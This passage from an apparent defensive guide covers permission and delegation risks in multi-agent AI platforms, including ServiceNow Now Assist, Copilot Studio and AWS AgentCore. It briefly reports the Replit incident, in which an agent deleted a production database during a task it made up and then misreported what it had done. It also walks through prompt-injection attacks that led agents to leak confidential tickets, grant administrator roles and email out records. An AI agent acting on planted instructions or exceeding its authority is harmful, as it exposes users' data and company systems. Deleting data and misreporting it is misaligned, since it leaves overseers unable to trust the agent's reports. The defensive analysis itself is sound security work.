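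The evidence for these entries is uneven. In their launch statement for the *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario (2025) write that the risks "are not theoretical" and name a real incident or exploit for six of the ten. They name none for privilege abuse, communication between agents or cascading failures, the three entries most concerned with delegation. At the end of 2025, attacks through delegation were apparently understood better than they were documented.

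OWASP covers failures without an attacker, which Ji and colleagues exclude by assumption. In the rogue agents category, Sotiropoulos cites a case at the coding company Replit, where an agent deleted a production database during a maintenance task it made up, then gave misleading answers about what it had done. A threat model that lists only outsiders would not cover this failure.

The list is incomplete as a guide to delegation because Sotiropoulos's recommended measures do not include a rule that authority must narrow at every hand-over. They do include credentials tied to one workflow and agents that prove their identity to each other, but proof of identity would not have helped in the invoice example, where every agent was what it claimed to be.

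MAESTRO is a method for finding threats, which Huang (2025), in *Agentic AI Threat Modeling Framework*, published through the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body. He divides an agent system into seven layers of technology:

- foundation models;
- data operations;
- agent frameworks;
- deployment and infrastructure;
- evaluation and observability;
- security and compliance;
- the agent ecosystem, where agents meet users and business applications.

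The user breaks the system into these layers, lists the threats in each, and looks for attacks that cross between layers. The user then ranks the threats by likelihood and impact, plans the defences, and builds and monitors them.

This list covers many of the threats that Dantuluri and Sundi exclude by assumption, such as tampered monitoring data or a compromised server. It also covers dangers specific to agent discovery, such as a manipulated registry and false descriptions of what an agent can do. Administrators should read that part before turning on discovery.

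MAESTRO is weaker on delegation. Huang lists privilege escalation as a threat that crosses layers, but the wholesaler's five agents all occupy the same layers, so someone looking for attacks between layers has no particular reason to examine the hand-overs between agents. His example for systems with a chain of command is an attacker who takes over a senior agent to control its subordinates. But the support desk's most exposed agent is a junior one, which puts the agents above it at risk. MAESTRO also has no rule that authority must narrow as agents delegate it.

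The playbook *MAESTRO* presents the method as a complement to OWASP's work on agent threats, and it makes sense to use both. In *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems*, Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty (2026) scored 16 frameworks against 193 threats and ranked OWASP's agent security initiative highest, at 65.3% coverage. But they also report that no framework covers a majority of the threats in any category. These findings are hard to reconcile unless 65.3% is an average score on their three-point scale, not the share of threats covered. The threat list also has limits, since a language model produced the first version and only one certified professional did the initial review. It is reasonable to start with OWASP because of its ranking, but not to assume that it covers two-thirds of the danger.

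### Calculating reach

The wholesaler can use the inventory to estimate roughly how much damage one hijacked agent could do, which neither framework covers. An agent's reach is the union of its own permissions and those of every agent it can call, directly or indirectly. In symbols, $R(a) = \bigcup_{b \in C(a)} P(b)$, where $P(b)$ is the set of permissions agent $b$ holds, and $C(a)$ contains agent $a$ and every agent it can call in either way.

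An analyst can work this out by hand by listing the agent's own permissions, adding those of each agent it can call, then those of each agent those agents can call, and so on until no new agents appear. A permission that two agents share counts once, but the wholesaler's agents share none, so the analyst can just add up the number of permissions each agent has.

| Connections allowed | Agents within the ticket reader's reach | Permissions |
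|---|---|---|
| None from the ticket reader | Itself | 2 |
| Ticket reader to records editor | Itself, records editor | 2 + 6 = 8 |
| The same, plus records editor to mail sender | Itself, records editor, mail sender | 2 + 6 + 2 = 10 |
| All agents may call one another | All five | 2 + 6 + 2 + 3 + 0 = 13 |

The ticket reader's reach grows from 8 to 10 between the second and third rows, even though nobody changes its settings. The sales manager, who owns the records editor, could make that change without the support manager hearing about it. Such changes are hard to track by eye because five agents have 20 possible one-way connections, and 12 agents, the average among Salesforce's respondents, would have 132. Gentyala advises blocking any communication between agents that the company has not explicitly declared, which would keep the list of connections short enough to review.

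The calculation can also be too low. If all the agents use one shared credential, the ticket reader reaches all 13 permissions without calling anyone, so the identities in the inventory matter as much as the connections. The ticket reader's replies are another route, because even with discovery off, it sends its summary to the orchestrator, which can assign work to every sub-agent. An attacker would also have to fool the orchestrator's model, but under Dantuluri and Sundi's assumption he might succeed. The wholesaler should record both figures for the ticket reader, 2 through its own calls and 13 if its replies can steer the orchestrator.

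A count also treats reading an invoice and releasing a payment as equal, so the list of permissions is more useful than the total. Some of the harm comes from combining permissions. Ji and colleagues cite a problem from Android phones, where one app can read private data, another can use the internet, and together they can leak what neither could leak alone. The wholesaler's records editor and mail sender pose the same risk.

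Dantuluri and Sundi measured reach in 2,000 randomly generated scenarios, in an artificial environment with 8,100 possible actions. With one shared credential, a compromised sub-agent reached all 8,100 every time, which follows from the design. When their token broker narrowed credentials to each task, the sub-agent reached 1.5 actions on average. The size of the drop depends on how large they made the environment. The more useful result is that narrowed reach depends only on the task, so it would not increase as the company added systems.

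### Whether total hijack is too strict

Real attacks rarely give someone complete control of a model, and developers have made models harder to fool. Surapani and colleagues prefer to describe models as "unreliable authorization subjects" rather than malicious. Planning for the worst also causes problems, because tight limits block some legitimate work and constant approval requests teach staff to accept them without reading.

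Assuming that an agent has been hijacked is a way to choose its limits, not an estimate of how often hijacks happen. An attacker chooses the text and can usually try again. If a planted instruction works only 1% of the time, and each attempt is independent, 100 tickets give him a 63% chance of at least one success. Filters can lower that 1%, but the wholesaler can't use them to work out what happens after a success. The assumption is also less restrictive than it may seem, because a hijacked agent is still allowed to do everything that somebody delegated to it. Dantuluri and Sundi argue that the main expense is operating the extra identity and checking systems, since the checks take far less time than the model does.

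The objection is stronger for the orchestrator. If it can pass on all 13 permissions for any request, an attacker who controls it can misuse them all without exceeding its authority. Assuming total hijack then produces the same bad result for every system with a powerful orchestrator, which doesn't help anyone choose between them. The assumption becomes useful again once each request carries only the authority it needs. Until the wholesaler can arrange that, it will have to rank its risks partly by likelihood, as MAESTRO recommends, and start with payments.

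The assumption is too generous in another respect, because it includes trust in the software that issues credentials and checks actions. Dantuluri and Sundi cite a study of 7,973 live MCP servers in which more than 40% offered their tools without any authentication. The same researchers tested 119 servers that used OAuth, a common standard for granting access, and found at least one flaw in each. A company's internal servers may be better than these, but the threat model should list each trusted component and the person who last checked it.

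## Checking which agents can call one another by default

A vendor's default settings may let agents call one another before the customer has decided whether they should. ServiceNow's Now Assist is probably the best-documented case. In November 2025, the security company AppOmni published research in which Aaron Costello, then its head of security research, made a harmless-looking agent call a more powerful one to benefit a user with almost no access.

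### Three defaults in Now Assist

Agent discovery in ServiceNow's Now Assist relies on two components. The AiA ReAct Engine assigns work to agents, and when it needs an agent for a task, the Orchestrator looks for the most suitable one. One agent can recruit another this way only if three conditions hold, and AppOmni found that the default settings met all of them.

1. The language model has to support discovery. Customers could choose between ServiceNow's own model and one from Azure OpenAI, and both supported it.
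2. The agents have to be on the same team. ServiceNow grouped agents into one team automatically when a customer deployed them to the same chat assistant, often without the customer realizing.
3. The agents have to be discoverable. ServiceNow marked every agent as discoverable when the customer published it.

A customer who published two agents to one assistant had therefore also allowed each to recruit the other. According to Costello, most users and even platform administrators don't know that the two components exist. All three conditions are necessary, so changing any one of them stops the agents from recruiting each other.

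### What the test showed

Costello deployed two of ServiceNow's prebuilt agents to a chat channel that only an administrator could use. One read support tickets to categorize them. The other could read, create and update records in a large family of tables. He also created a user who could file tickets but not read anyone else's. As that user, he filed a ticket with an instruction planted in its description. The instruction targeted the contents of another ticket that the user was not allowed to open.

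The administrator then set the first agent to work on the planted ticket. The agent followed the instruction, the platform brought in the records agent, and the confidential text ended up in the low-privileged user's ticket, where he could read it. In other tests, Costello got agents to assign the administrator role to a malicious user and email the contents of records out of the system.

Costello's attack worked even though ServiceNow's prompt-injection protection was on throughout, so customers can't rely on that filter alone. His test doesn't measure how well the filter works, because he does not say how many attempts he made or how many it stopped. He also built AgentGuard, the monitoring product that AppOmni sells for this problem, but his commercial interest matters less than usual because ServiceNow confirmed the behaviour. The AI Agent Index classifies the finding as risk research,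 not as an incident, and there seems to be no public report of anyone using the technique against a real company.

### Why it mattered who started the task

Unless a customer configures them otherwise, Now Assist agents run with the privileges of the user who started the interaction. This prevents users from using an agent to bypass their own access limits. For example, if a junior clerk asks an agent for the payroll, the agent can open only what the clerk could open.

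The rule protects against a dishonest user, but not against a dishonest author of a record. In Costello's test, the user was an honest administrator. Each access check compared the request with the administrator's rights and passed, because an administrator may read and update any ticket. The checks did not cover who had written the words that the agent was following. Hardy's compiler failed in much the same way.

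Every task on the channel ran with an administrator's rights, so limiting the channel to administrators made the attack more valuable, even though the limit looks like a precaution. If an agent had opened the same ticket for another low-privileged user, it could have accessed only what that user could.

### What ServiceNow changed

ServiceNow told AppOmni that the behaviour was intended, and updated its documentation to explain the settings more clearly. Costello likewise told The Hacker News that the problem "isn't a bug in the AI; it's expected behavior", and that the settings are easy to overlook.

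ServiceNow does not appear to have announced any change to the three defaults since then, although it has changed the settings around them. ServiceNow's *Select channels and status for an AI agent*, from late November 2025, requires an administrator to select which assistants can invoke an agent. ServiceNow's *Managing AI agents in Assistant Designer* (March 2026) describes a switch for allowing the agent, and a list of assistants in which it "becomes discoverable". Administrators therefore now choose which assistants an agent joins, but two agents allowed in the same assistant could still end up on one team. The same page explains "discoverable" as meaning that the assistant invokes the agent when it matches something a user says. That explanation does not mention that other agents might find the agent too.

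ServiceNow now offers a wider choice of models than AppOmni described. Its *Now Assist AI agents release notes* list newer default models, as well as Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude. Costello warned that support for discovery might change, so customers have to check whether the model they currently use supports it.

The access changes probably matter more. Victor Chen, a ServiceNow employee, says customers must now specify who can discover and use each agent before saving it. This requirement would not have stopped the attack, because the administrator was entitled to use both agents. ServiceNow's *Implement access control in Now Assist AI agents* says these access lists determine who can start an agent, not what it can do once it is running.

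The December 2025 release added a limit on what a running agent can do. Under "role masking", an agent that runs as the invoking user gets only those of the user's roles that also appear on an approved list:

$$\text{agent's roles} = \text{user's roles} \cap \text{approved roles}$$

If an administrator holds 40 roles and the approved list for a ticket agent contains only the role for reading tickets, the agent runs with that one role. ServiceNow's *Define security controls for an AI agent* requires masking for such agents, although an administrator with the right access can tick a box that allows all roles, which ServiceNow advises against. Masking does not apply to an agent that runs under its own dedicated account. According to ServiceNow's *Role masking for AI agents*, the agent can use all of that account's roles, and customers can use such accounts to give an agent elevated access.

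Role masking would have made Costello's attack less useful, because it lets a ticket agent run without the administrator's full rights. But a records agent must have a role that lets it change records, so its mask can't remove that ability. Chen writes that when a customer masks a whole workflow, the narrower set of roles also applies to the workflow's agents and tools. Customers who use discovery should test whether the same happens when one agent recruits another.

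### The flaw that ServiceNow patched

Costello also found a second ServiceNow problem, which is easily confused with the discovery case and which ServiceNow treated as a defect. It affected Now Assist and the Virtual Agent API, which lets outside programs send messages to ServiceNow's chatbot. AppOmni's *Agentic AI security vulnerability* identifies two faults: ServiceNow had shipped certain integrations with the same secret for every customer, and those integrations accepted an email address as proof of identity. Someone with no account could therefore impersonate any user whose address they knew and run agents in that user's name. Costello demonstrated this by creating a new administrator account.

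| | Agent discovery | Impersonation flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | Default settings working as designed | A shared secret and weak identity checks |
| What an attacker needs | The ability to write to a record | A user's email address |
| ServiceNow's response | Clearer documentation | A patch, within a week |
| What the customer must do | Review the settings | Upgrade, if it hosts the software itself |

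AppOmni reported the flaw on 23 October 2025, and ServiceNow fixed it on 30 October. CyberScoop's *ServiceNow patches critical AI platform flaw that could allow user impersonation* gives its severity as 9.3 out of 10 and reports that ServiceNow had no evidence that anyone had exploited it before the fix. MITRE's public record, *CVE-2025-12420*, is dated 12 January 2026. The repaired versions are 5.1.18 and 5.2.19 of Now Assist AI Agents, and 3.15.2 and 4.0.4 of the Virtual Agent API. AppOmni and MITRE disagree slightly about the earliest affected version of Now Assist AI Agents, so a company that hosts its own copy should simply upgrade.

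Security teams often look for known flaws with a scanner that compares software versions with the public list. Such a scanner could find the impersonation flaw but would miss the discovery settings, which are not on the list. No software version fixes those settings, so a fully patched system can still have them.

Both of Costello's demonstrations used ServiceNow's prebuilt Record Management agent, which ServiceNow removed after he reported the impersonation flaw. Nobody can now repeat the discovery test with that agent, but AppOmni warns that customers may build equally powerful agents. Costello also found that an active agent could run even if nobody had deployed it to a channel, as long as the user had the necessary permissions. Switching off an unused agent is therefore safer than only leaving it out of every assistant. ServiceNow's AI Control Tower management tool flags agents that have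 been idle for more than 90 days.

### Connected agents in Copilot Studio

Microsoft chose a similar default for Copilot Studio. Microsoft's *Connect to an existing Copilot Studio agent* states that, by default, "any agent can connect to another agent in the same environment". An environment is a container in which a company keeps a group of agents under common policies. Somebody still has to add the connection by hand, and they must either own the agent being connected or have had it shared with them. That agent must also already be published.

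In Now Assist, the platform can pick a helper agent while a task is running, whereas in Copilot Studio a person picks it beforehand. Copilot Studio also limits how far a chain can grow by not letting an agent that has its own connected agents serve as a connected agent for another.

*Connected Agents*, by Zenity Labs, the research arm of a company that sells agent security software, found no way within Copilot Studio for an agent's owner to see which other agents had connected to it. Calls from other agents did not appear in the agent's activity tab. In Zenity's demonstration, a customer support agent sends email from its owner's mailbox. A colleague who is about to leave the company connects his own agent to it and sends messages that appear to come from the owner.

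*Copilot Studio Feature Enables Silent AI Backdoors* (Underhill, 2025) describes this as abuse without visible audit events. Zenity, however, reports that the calling agent's log did show the call. That doesn't help the called agent's owner much, because the attacker controls the calling agent and the owner may not know it exists. Zenity also advises companies to assume that anyone on the internet can reach an agent with the feature turned on. This is literally true only if someone has connected it to an agent the public can use, but it is a sensible assumption when deciding which tools to expose.

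Microsoft does not seem to have replied publicly to Zenity's report. Its closest response is a blog post listing ten common mistakes in configuring Copilot Studio agents (Microsoft, 2026). The list omits connected agents but includes the condition that made Zenity's demonstration harmful, which is that a tool runs on the credentials of the agent's maker. Everyone who uses such an agent inherits the maker's permissions, which Microsoft calls a path to privilege escalation. Microsoft says that tools use the end user's credentials by default and that makers get a warning if they change this. Elsewhere in the post, however, it says that the maker's credentials are the default for "certain tools", so an administrator has to check each tool. In July 2026, Microsoft listed a setting, still in development, that would let administrators block the use of makers' credentials altogether (Microsoft, 2026).

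In ServiceNow's case, an outsider supplies the text for a task started by someone with valuable permissions. In Zenity's demonstration, an insider starts a task that uses the owner's permissions. Using the end user's credentials instead fixes the problem Zenity demonstrated, but not the one in ServiceNow.

### Checking the connections

The first step is to use the live settings to list which agents can call one another. A ServiceNow administrator can find each team's members in the Teams and Team members tables, which the *Now Assist AI agents reference* describes. For each team, the administrator then notes which agents are discoverable and whether the current model supports discovery. A separate switch lets third-party agents reach ServiceNow's agents. If it is on, the list of possible callers also includes agents from outside the company.

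A connected agent in Copilot Studio may not show which agents call it, so an administrator has to open the Agents page of every agent in the environment, record what each one connects to, and use that list to work out which agents call which. Microsoft's inventory tool shows all the agents in all environments, including those whose owners have left. Any agent that no other agent needs to call should have the setting "Let other agents connect to and use this one" turned off, and Zenity recommends doing so before publishing. Declarative agents are easier to review. According to Microsoft's *Connect to other agents from a declarative agent*, the manifest of a declarative agent, a file that a reviewer can read, has to name the agents it can connect to.

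The next check is whether each team contains only the agents that one task needs. AppOmni recommends this so that an agent that reads outside text can't call one that makes privileged changes. Copilot Studio has no direct equivalent of a team, but connections between agents stay inside an environment, so separate environments can keep agents apart in a similar way.

The final check covers tools that change records, send messages or pay money. AppOmni found that its attacks worked only when tools ran without supervision, and it advises customers to require a person's approval for privileged tools. The system property `sn_aia.enable_usecase_tool_execution_mode_override` can cancel that requirement. It is off by default and should stay off. Approval also depends on the system correctly identifying the person who gives it. In the patched flaw, the records agent asked for confirmation, but the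 attacker was impersonating the administrator and could confirm the action.

If a company finds a dangerous connection and can't redesign its agent teams right away, it can set `sn_nowassist_va.router_redirect_va_agentic` to NEVER, which stops ServiceNow's chatbot from using agents and limits it to answering questions.

### Splitting the wholesaler's agents

Suppose the kitchen wholesaler has turned on agent discovery and left all its agents on one team, so the ticket reader can reach all 13 permissions. The wholesaler then puts the ticket reader and records editor on one team, and the mail sender and invoice payer on another. The ticket reader can now reach only 8 permissions, which don't include sending email or releasing payments. The second team has the other 5, and each agent keeps its own permissions.

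The split works only if each team has its own orchestrator, because a shared one could still pass text from the ticket reader to the invoice payer. Now Assist searches for a helper only within the team attached to the channel where the conversation began, so the wholesaler would attach its teams to different assistants.

The drawback is that some jobs no longer run from start to finish. After an address change, the support manager has to start a second job to tell the customer. If that takes one minute and the desk handles 60 address changes a day, the firm loses an hour of staff time daily. A developer could recover most of that time by adding a fixed step in ordinary code that sends the same standard notice after every change. The notice must not include text from the ticket reader, or planted instructions could pass between the teams again. Complaints that end in a refund are harder to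 automate because they need agents from both teams. A person would have to pass the request between them, though the wholesaler may want someone to review refunds anyway.

Splitting the agents into teams leaves much of the risk in place. The first team pairs an agent that reads strangers' text with one that changes records, the same combination Costello exploited. A customer could still plant an instruction in a ticket to have another customer's details copied into his own record, where he might see them through the web shop. Putting the ticket reader on its own team would prevent this, but an employee would then have to pass every correction to the records editor. AppOmni itself says that separate teams don't remove the risk and only limit an attacker to what the agents on one team can do.

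The teams still share data. The records editor can change customer records, and the mail sender looks up email addresses that may come from those records. A hijacked records editor could leave an instruction in a record for the mail sender to read later, which would spread the attack to the second team without either agent calling the other. The wholesaler can reduce this risk by having ordinary code fetch the address, check that it is formatted as an email address, and give the mail sender nothing else from the record.

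The split also doesn't change whose rights the agents use. If the wholesaler's system administrator clears the ticket queue while the support manager is on holiday, agents that run as the invoking user may gain any administrator rights their masks allow. The simplest precaution is for the administrator to do that work from a second account with no more access than the support desk needs.

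## Checking the permissions an agent starts with

Putting agents on separate teams limits which ones a platform will connect, but an agent in a cloud account may also be able to use its execution role to contact others directly. If that role lets it start any agent in the account, a hijacked agent can bypass the team settings. Someone therefore has to read the roles, which a set-up tool may have written instead of an employee.

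Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is probably the best-documented example. Two research teams examined the roles its agents received by default, and Amazon Web Services (AWS) responded to both.

### How a set-up tool creates a role

AWS offers a starter toolkit that gets an agent running on AgentCore quickly. A developer names the agent, chooses a few settings and launches it. According to Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, the toolkit then creates the environment in which the agent runs, a memory store for its conversations, a repository for its container image (a package of the agent's code and whatever it needs to run), and an execution role. The developer can have a working agent without reading the role.

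A role contains statements, each listing actions and the resources they apply to. For example, a statement might allow an agent to read the memory store `memory/ticket-reader`. A statement can also use an asterisk as a wildcard that matches any name, so `memory/*` covers every memory store in the account, including those of other agents.

A wildcard also covers resources that don't exist yet. Suppose the kitchen wholesaler gives its five agents roles that contain a wildcard, and next year adds a sixth agent to answer staff questions about pay. The five older agents can read the new agent's memory from its first day, even though nobody has edited their roles. Giving each agent its own role does not prevent this, because five roles with the same wildcard allow as much as one shared role.

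Wildcards are convenient for a set-up tool because the same text works for every customer. A broad role also avoids the errors that an overly narrow one causes when the agent needs a permission it lacks. Unit 42 concludes that the toolkit's defaults favour easy deployment over least privilege. The permissions for memory and images could presumably have been both narrow and easy to deploy, since the toolkit creates the memory store and the repository itself and could write their names into the role.

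### What the toolkit's roles allowed

Unit 42 found wildcards in four groups of permissions, and named the result "Agent God Mode".

| The role allowed an agent to | The wildcard covered | What this exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Read and change memory | Every agent's memory | Users' conversations, and the context other agents rely on |
| Download container images | Every image repository in the account | Source code, internal files and configuration |
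| Use code interpreters | Every code interpreter | Whatever each interpreter's own role permits |
| Start agents | Every agent | The abilities of agents with higher privileges |

Unit 42 considers the permission to download images perhaps the most serious problem. It covered every image in the same account, including those of software unrelated to agents. The permission also weakened the protection of agents' memory. To open another agent's memory, an attacker needed the store's identifier, which is hard to guess, but Unit 42 found one in an image that the same role could download.

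Code interpreters are easier to overlook. A code interpreter is a separate environment in which an agent can run code, and the code runs with the interpreter's permissions instead of the agent's. If the wholesaler's finance team had an interpreter with access to the accounts for its month-end reports, the ticket reader could have used that interpreter as a confused deputy to reach the accounts, even though the ticket reader's own role gives it no access to them.

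With a toolkit role, the wholesaler's ticket reader could start every other agent, which would raise its reach through its own calls from 2 permissions to 13, even if the orchestrator ignored all its output. Its reach would also include the other agents' code and memories. The inventory's "agents it can call" column therefore has to include calls that the role permits, as well as connections in the platform's settings.

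Palo Alto Networks sells products that detect over-broad roles, but AWS did not dispute the finding. It told Unit 42 that the generated roles have "a flat permission structure" that does not follow least privilege, and that they "should never be used in a production system". Mitigant's *AgentCore or AgentSore* describes how the security company later turned the weakness into a simulated attack that customers can run on their own systems. Unit 42 demonstrated what an attacker could do but did not report a real victim.

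AWS also added a warning to its documentation that the default roles are "designed for development and testing purposes" and recommended that customers write their own for production. The advice is sound, but it helps only people who read the page, and much of the toolkit's appeal is that users don't have to learn about roles. Trial agents that work well also tend to stay in use, and once colleagues rely on one, it is effectively in production with the same role it had during the trial.

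### The AgentCorruption disclosure

On 8 October 2026, Zenity Labs published AgentCorruption, an attack that started with an agent open to the public and ended with access to the other AgentCore agents in the same account and region. AWS divides its service into geographical areas called regions. On its *Security Research* page, Zenity Labs describes the default role and stolen credentials as "an entry point to the entire region".

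Once the researchers had one agent's credentials, what they could do with them depended on its role. Cornelißen (2026), in *AgentCorruption*, lists what the default role allowed:

- finding the names of every agent and memory store in the region;
- downloading every agent's container image;
- starting internal agents that the public should never reach;
- reading users' private conversations with other agents;
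- changing those conversations and the agents' long-term memory;
- retrieving stored passwords and keys for connected services.

A thief can use the stored keys to do damage beyond AWS. If the wholesaler kept a key for its courier's system in AWS, a thief could keep using it after the wholesaler fixed the role, until somebody cancelled the key. Changes to memory can also outlast the original access. Cornelißen points out that the stolen credentials expire within hours, while a false entry in an agent's long-term memory remains and can keep directing its behaviour. A company that finds signs of misuse should therefore replace the keys and inspect the memories, as well as narrow the role.

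AgentCore runs each agent in its own small virtual machine to keep agents apart. But the researchers got the other agents' data without breaking into those machines, because the role authorized them to request it from AWS.

Zenity's research may well concern the same role that Unit 42 reported. In its summary, Zenity Labs calls the role "the agent's default execution role" but does not name the tool that created it. Both roles gave an agent access to other agents' memory and images and let it start any other agent. However, only Unit 42 mentions access to code interpreters, and only Cornelißen lists stored keys. Unit 42 also describes access across the whole account, not one region. The teams may have tested different versions of the role or different parts of it.

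### How long the default role stayed broad

Cornelißen gives Zenity's dates, and the two earliest reports to AWS are easy to mix up.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 25 December 2025 | Zenity reports that an outsider can obtain an agent's credentials |
| 12 January 2026 | Zenity reports that the default role is too broad |
| 14 February | AWS makes the credentials of newly deployed agents harder to obtain |
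| 25 February | AWS says it is working on the cause; the role is unchanged |
| 12 April | AWS closes the December report as "informative" |
| 22 June | Zenity checks the role again and finds it unchanged |
| 29 September | Zenity finds the role much narrower |
| 8 October | Zenity publishes its research |

Zenity knows only that AWS narrowed the role between the June and September checks, 161 to 260 days after the January report. If this was the role that Unit 42 reported on 17 November 2025, AWS had already known about it for 56 days by the January report, and took 217 to 316 days in total to narrow it.

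By September, the default role no longer let an agent start other agents, read their private conversations or retrieve stored keys. Customers could always have written a narrower role themselves, but those who hadn't seen AWS's warning had little reason to.

AWS does not regard the matter as a vulnerability. A spokesperson told reporters that the research showed "expected and documented behavior". *AWS Bedrock AgentCore Flaw Allowed Attackers to Hijack AI Agents* (Eswar, 2026) reports that AWS was referring to an agent's access to the credentials of its own role. AWS has a reasonable case on that point, because an agent needs credentials to use cloud services and AWS's documentation warned that any code running beside the agent could get them too.

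That reply does not address how much the role allowed. AWS had already told Unit 42 that the toolkit's roles did not follow least privilege, and it later narrowed the default role. Eswar also reports AWS's advice that an execution role should have no more privileges than the people who can invoke the agent. A public chatbot with the old default role did not follow that advice, because anyone on the internet could invoke it and the role let it read other agents' conversations, which almost none of those people should be able to do.

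Spcnet.it's *AgentCorruption* (2026) reports no known attacks using the technique and no entry for it in the public list of software flaws. A scanner that relies on that list won't find a role with broad permissions, just as it won't find ServiceNow's discovery settings.

### Agents that act as the person who built them

Agents in Copilot Studio often have too much access because they use a person's access. In Zenity's email demonstration, the harm came from an agent using the credentials of its maker, the person who built it. The risk from maker credentials depends on how many people can use the agent. Microsoft's February 2026 list has maker credentials and broad sharing as separate items, but each increases the risk from the other.

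Suppose the wholesaler's sales manager builds an agent that uses her credentials to look up orders and profit margins. If she shares it with two colleagues, they can see whatever the agent can look up. If she shares it with all 80 employees, the other 79 can. If she also turns off the sign-in requirement, which is another mistake on the list, anyone with the link can. Nobody has changed the employees' own permissions, so a review of their accounts wouldn't reveal the problem.

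The agent's access could also grow without anyone changing the agent. If the sales manager takes over purchasing and gains access to supplier contracts, a tool that uses her credentials may gain that access too. The agent may also keep working after she stops using it. Microsoft warns that people can still call a published agent that has been idle for weeks, and that a forgotten action that uses its maker's credentials might still trigger privileged operations. Agents can also keep running after their owners leave the company.

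Copilot Studio warns makers when they turn off the sign-in requirement or use their own credentials. The person who sees the warning has usually just decided that the setting is acceptable, and the security team may not hear about it. In an example from Microsoft, a support employee connects a help desk agent to a company database and turns off authentication because only colleagues will use the agent. It goes live without an alert or a review, and Microsoft says it has more than half of the ten risks it lists.

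Administrators have stronger controls, but they have to set them up. They can limit how many people a maker may share an agent with, and they can block agents that don't require a sign-in, in one environment or across the company. Microsoft says it sees these mistakes repeatedly in real systems, but its list gives no figures, so the order shouldn't be read as a ranking by frequency. A company with little time should probably start with agents that use their maker's credentials and are shared with many people.

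### Google's edit permission

Who can change an agent also needs checking. Fadilpašić (*Experts say they were able to create a rogue agent*, 13 July 2026) reported that researchers had used a single edit permission to create a rogue agent on Google's AI platform. One compromised agent could then take over every other agent in the same project, the container Google's cloud customers use to group resources. The product was apparently Dialogflow CX, Google's tool for building chatbots.

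In the AgentCore cases, the agent had excessive permissions. Here the attack began with permission to edit an agent, which a company might easily give to a contractor who writes a chatbot's replies. That permission nominally lets the contractor change some wording, but he could use it to control every agent in the project.

The wholesaler should add a column to its inventory for everyone who can edit each agent, alongside the existing column for everyone who can write to the agent's data. Until it has confirmed that editing one agent can't affect the others, it should give edit rights only to people it would trust with every agent in the project. A contractor could work in a separate project, and an employee could copy the finished text over.

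### Reviewing the roles

The review starts with the identities in the inventory. The reviewer records who or what created each role, and when. Code interpreters need their own entries, and so do gateways, which connect agents to tools. AWS notes in its guidance that an AgentCore gateway operates under a single execution role, so a review that covers only the agents' roles would miss the gateway's role. The list should also include roles left over from trials, and the company can delete any unused ones.

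The reviewer then replaces each wildcard with the names of the resources the agent needs. For the ticket reader's memory, the change might look like this.

| | Permission in plain words | Memory stores covered |
|---|---|---|
| Before | The ticket reader may read and change the memory of any agent in this account. | All 5, and any added later |
| After | The ticket reader may read and add to its own memory. | 1 |

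The new version also limits the action, because an agent that only adds notes doesn't need to rewrite old ones. If the ticket reader handles each ticket separately, it may not need a memory, in which case the wholesaler can delete its memory permission. The wholesaler should also delete the ticket reader's permission to start other agents. The orchestrator needs that permission, but only for the four sub-agents, each listed by name. Some cloud actions can't be tied to a single resource, so their permissions need a wildcard. The reviewer should record the reason for keeping each of these wildcards so that the next reviewer doesn't have to work it out again.

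AWS recommends starting with no permissions and adding what each task requires, because trimming a broad role often leaves unneeded permissions in place. Its IAM Access Analyzer tool can draft a role from logs of what the agent has done. This is a useful start, but a month of logs won't include a job that runs once a year. If someone has hijacked the agent, the logs may contain the attacker's actions, and the draft would then permit them. A person who knows the agent's job should read the draft before the company uses it.

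AWS also recommends a permission boundary, which limits the permissions a role can grant. The agent gets only the permissions that appear in both the role and the boundary. If a developer adds access to every stored key to the role, but the boundary doesn't include stored keys, the agent doesn't get that access. A boundary is especially useful when a set-up tool creates the role, because it limits the role even if nobody has read the role's permissions yet. The boundary should allow less than the account as a whole does, or it will have no effect.

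An agent's role needs narrowing even if its instructions tell it not to contact other agents. *Your AI agent's system prompt is not a security control* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that AWS and the security training organisation SANS regard such instructions as suggestions and recommend default-deny, under which the system refuses everything that no rule allows. After narrowing a role, the reviewer should check that the agent can still do its job and that AWS refuses its requests for another agent's memory. *AWS Uses Automated Reasoning to Verify AI-Agent Access Controls* (EconoTimes) reports that, according to Amazon's security chief, the company's Greenlight system examines agents' access controls using automated reasoning, a mathematical way of analysing rules.

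#### Separating public and internal agents

Reviewers can miss a wildcard, so public and internal agents should be in separate cloud accounts. AWS emphasized in its reply to Zenity that access between accounts requires explicit authorization, so a wildcard in the public account can't by itself grant access to the internal one. In Zenity's demonstration, an internal agent in a separate account would have been out of reach unless the company had connected the two accounts.

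For this purpose, an agent counts as public if it reads text that outsiders can write. The wholesaler's ticket reader belongs in the public account because anyone can file a ticket, even though the agent has no public chat window. The invoice payer belongs in the internal account, but it reads invoices from suppliers, who are also outsiders, so the wholesaler might give it a separate account.

Separate accounts take more administration, and the orchestrator needs explicit permission to start the ticket reader in the other account. That permission should name only the ticket reader. Planted text can still reach the orchestrator through the ticket reader's summary, but a hijacked ticket reader can no longer start the invoice payer or read its memory directly.

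#### Removing makers' credentials

Microsoft publishes ready-made searches for its Defender security product that find agents that use their makers' credentials, are shared with the whole organisation, or have owners whose accounts no longer work. A company should normally switch each tool that uses a maker's credentials to those of the person using the agent.

Some users will then find that the agent no longer works for them, because they never had access to the data. The data's owner has to decide whether to give them access. If drivers need delivery times but not profit margins, the wholesaler could give them access to a report that contains only delivery times. If an agent needs access that its users lack, a dedicated account with that one permission is safer than a manager's account, because it won't gain new permissions when the manager changes jobs.

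Makers sometimes also paste passwords or keys into an agent's instructions or actions. Switching the credentials setting doesn't affect these, so the company has to move them to a secrets manager and replace any that other people could have read.

#### Rechecking after upgrades

The wholesaler should repeat the review whenever it upgrades a platform, toolkit or code library. Even if the vendor has since narrowed its default role, a role that a tool created last year is in the customer's own account and could still have its old permissions. On AgentCore, any role that a set-up tool created before 29 September 2026 needs checking by hand.

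An upgrade may also fix only part of a problem. *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Flaws Could Expose AWS Credentials* (Mascellino, 2026) describes two flaws in AgentCore's Python software kit, separate from the problems with roles. The security company BeyondTrust found that the kit did not properly check the names of software packages before installing them in a code interpreter. An attacker could use a malicious name to run commands there and expose the credentials of the interpreter's role. AWS tried to fix this in version 1.6.1, but BeyondTrust got around the fix, so companies that had upgraded to that version were still vulnerable. AWS released another fix in version 1.18.1.

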